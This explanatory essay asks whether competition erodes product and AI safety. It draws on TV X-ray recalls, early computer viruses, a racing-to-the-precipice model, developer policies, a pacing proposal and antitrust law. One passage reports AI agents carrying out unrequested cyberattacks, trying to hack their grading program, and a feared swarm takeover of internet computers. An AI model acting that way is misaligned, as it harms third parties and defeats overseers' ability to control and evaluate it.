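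Tests later that year raised concerns about as many as 112,000 sets in all, from almost every manufacturer, according to ArtsJournal's *When Televisions Were Radioactive* (2018). By late July a congressional committee was questioning the industry. Until then, state and local governments had set the rules, and *The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968* (Tran, 2006) describes those rules as inconsistent and ineffective.

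President Lyndon Johnson signed the new federal law in October 1968. The Food and Drug Administration dates the limit on X-rays from televisions to December 1969, more than two years after the recall. The agency has found no evidence that these X-rays injured anyone, and most sets gave off no measurable radiation.

None of these accounts attributes the fault to a rush to market. It appeared in many companies' television sets, so the technology may have been a bigger cause than any one company's haste.

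### Viruses and spam

Competition probably did more to make PCs unsafe. Buyers could see new features but couldn't easily judge whether a program was secure. Microsoft let Word documents contain small programs, which offices used to automate their work. The Melissa virus of March 1999 used this feature to spread. When someone opened an infected document, the virus emailed it to the first 50 addresses in their address book. The ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 emailed itself to everyone in the address book, overwrote files, and reached millions of PCs within days.

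In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. The company then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months to look for flaws. By then it had already beaten most of its competitors, so it could pause without much risk, but it had also waited years to do so.

Email companies learned to filter out most spam, but they never fully solved the problem.

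### When later repair is enough

In each of these cases, companies released a product, people discovered a fault and somebody fixed it later. This works if the harm is limited, someone notices it in time and the damage can be undone. Television owners couldn't see or feel X-rays, so instruments were needed to detect them. General Electric could then modify the sets because they were physical objects in people's homes. ILOVEYOU's victims noticed it quickly, but those without backups lost their files for good.

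Many faults in AI products meet these conditions. If a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, its developer can correct the model for everyone. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A more serious case was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to hack the program grading them. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Repairing the model afterwards would not undo harm on that scale.

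### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which nobody gets a second try. Each team has a skill level, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

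A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets *1 − e*, where *e* measures the teams' hostility to one another. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (µ = 1) don't know how skilled either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, there is never a disaster, and each team's average payoff is 0.5. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1 wins 59.5% of the time, which raises its average payoff to about 0.54. Both teams therefore have an incentive to cut safety.

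The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5. If one team then gave up another 0.01 of safety, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Since a win is now worth only 0.5, that would raise its average payoff by 0.005. But the team would already have won half the time, and making those wins slightly more dangerous would lower its payoff by the same amount. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's average payoff has dropped to 0.25. Both would have done better if neither had cut safety.

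With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is less than *en*. Otherwise it is zero. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know more, which give the other columns of this table.

| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
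| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, so a shakeout would make it safer. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters far more than shortcuts, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, so governments that treat AI as a weapon would tend to raise it. The risk also falls as skill becomes more important relative to shortcuts.

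Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's skill and hostility is complete, the leader can be only as safe as its lead in skill allows. If it leads by 0.1, its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Public rankings show AI developers roughly how close they are, which by this reasoning encourages them to take fewer precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

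In a case the paper doesn't consider, one team in the two-team example promises complete safety whatever its rival does. If the rival believes the promise, its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The rival then wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The careful team wins less often than before, but its average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. So one team's restraint can help a great deal, provided its rivals believe the promise and the team can survive losing more often.

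These results depend on strong assumptions. The race has a single finish line, and only the winner's AI can do good or harm. Each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody learns from a small accident. Every precaution slows a team down, and there are no customers or regulators. In a LessWrong discussion of the *ai arms race* model, one reader objected that teams need some safety just to make a product that works. The model therefore describes a race to a decisive invention better than a contest for customers. The temptation it describes, to give up safety for speed, doesn't depend on the exact percentages, which aren't forecasts.

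### Do customers and courts reward safety?

In an ordinary market, a company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers and face lawsuits. General Electric had to deal with 90,000 unsafe televisions, and Microsoft stopped work on new features for two months to work on security. Businesses are unlikely to give an AI agent access to their accounts if they think it might steal from them, so some safety work helps a developer sell its product.

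Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, so it is weak evidence of the effect's strength. He also admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

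Liability deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. Consider a company worth $100 billion that could earn an extra $2 billion by skipping a test, at a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The average cost to society is $5 billion. But the company can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own average loss is only $1 billion, and it still profits on average by skipping the test. Customer demand for safety doesn't solve this problem either, because many victims may never have bought the product.

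Having fewer competitors would not necessarily make products safer, even though the model suggests it would. A company without serious rivals has less to lose by ignoring complaints. A flaw can also reach more people when most of them use the same product. The ILOVEYOU worm, which ran only on Windows, spread as far as it did partly because nearly all personal computers used Windows.

### What AI developers have done under pressure

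The evidence that competition has weakened AI safety consists mostly of reports, policies and statements, not measurements. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true, and fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing.

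That month OpenAI also wrote into its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't good enough. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Both companies' written reasoning is much the same as the reasoning in the model. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

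Yet developers did slow down at times. Siegler (2026) reported in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and that OpenAI was pausing development of some models while it worked on possible misalignment. He also mentions less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to control spending before going public. Still, a company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to announce a pause.

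A better study would record how long each developer tests a model before release and what those tests cover, then check whether developers test less when a rival is close behind. Developers would have to publish this information in a comparable form.

### The proposal to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, in response to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the recent acceleration of AI research by AI. He wants developers to keep training models, but to improve them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

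His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

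Huamani reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing is harmful but doesn't trust the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* also questions Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. Evaluators without that power can expose a broken promise but can't make a company keep it.

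It is also unclear how much time American developers could gain on their own. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, much less than the year or two Amodei wants. The gap might take longer than seven months to close, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders and would have less to copy. But the plan probably needs either an agreement with China or effective chip controls.

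Several proposals would give outsiders a larger role in checking AI models and their developers. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry standards body to test them, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require only the top developers to accept independent audits. A bipartisan Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors. John Thune, the Senate majority leader and one of that proposal's sponsors, said passing anything soon would be difficult.

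On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

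In November Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, it would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposes stopping development altogether.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

Any AI company is free to slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because customers would get worse products than under competition. Some legal experts Yildirim cites think a coordinated pause could count as "output restriction", much like an agreement among factories to produce less.

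Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on these grounds on September 18. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a waiver from antitrust law, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

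Sincere concern about safety may not be a legal defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

Earlier industries did cooperate legally, but usually on something other than the pace of improvement.

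| Agreement | What the companies agreed on | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Television standard, 1941 | The signal that sets would receive | The FCC adopted it |
| Colour television patent pool, 1958 | Free use of one another's patents | An antitrust settlement required it |
| Car makers' pollution-control pool, 1950s | Sharing patents and, the government alleged, delaying new equipment | The Justice Department sued in 1969 |
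| AI pacing, proposed in 2026 | Limits on how fast models improve | Not settled |

Television makers that accepted the 1941 standard could still compete to make better sets, and RCA's licences left its competitors free to outsell it. The car makers' pool is a closer but discouraging precedent for a pacing agreement. The government accused the companies of using it to avoid competing over cleaner cars, and they settled the case. But the stated purpose of slowing down AI is to make the product safer, which could make a judge or Congress more sympathetic.

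Sharing safety information is easier to defend legally. Lehane pointed out that airlines may already do so, and he didn't expect to need a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But airlines share accident reports without agreeing to fly fewer planes, so their example supports joint research more than a limit on the pace of AI development.

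Congress could create an antitrust exemption. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to allow some cooperation on safety, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the request for an exemption as a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

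Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the companies he criticises. But the worry has some precedent, since the 1941 television standard was close to the one RCA wanted.

A rule like the 1969 limit on X-rays from televisions could avoid much of the antitrust problem. That limit applied to every manufacturer, so none of them had to agree with its rivals about when to launch a product. A government could similarly require every frontier model to pass the same safety tests before release, which would slow only the developers whose models failed. However, while an inspector could measure a television's X-rays with a meter, researchers don't yet have a comparably reliable test of whether an AI model will behave safely.
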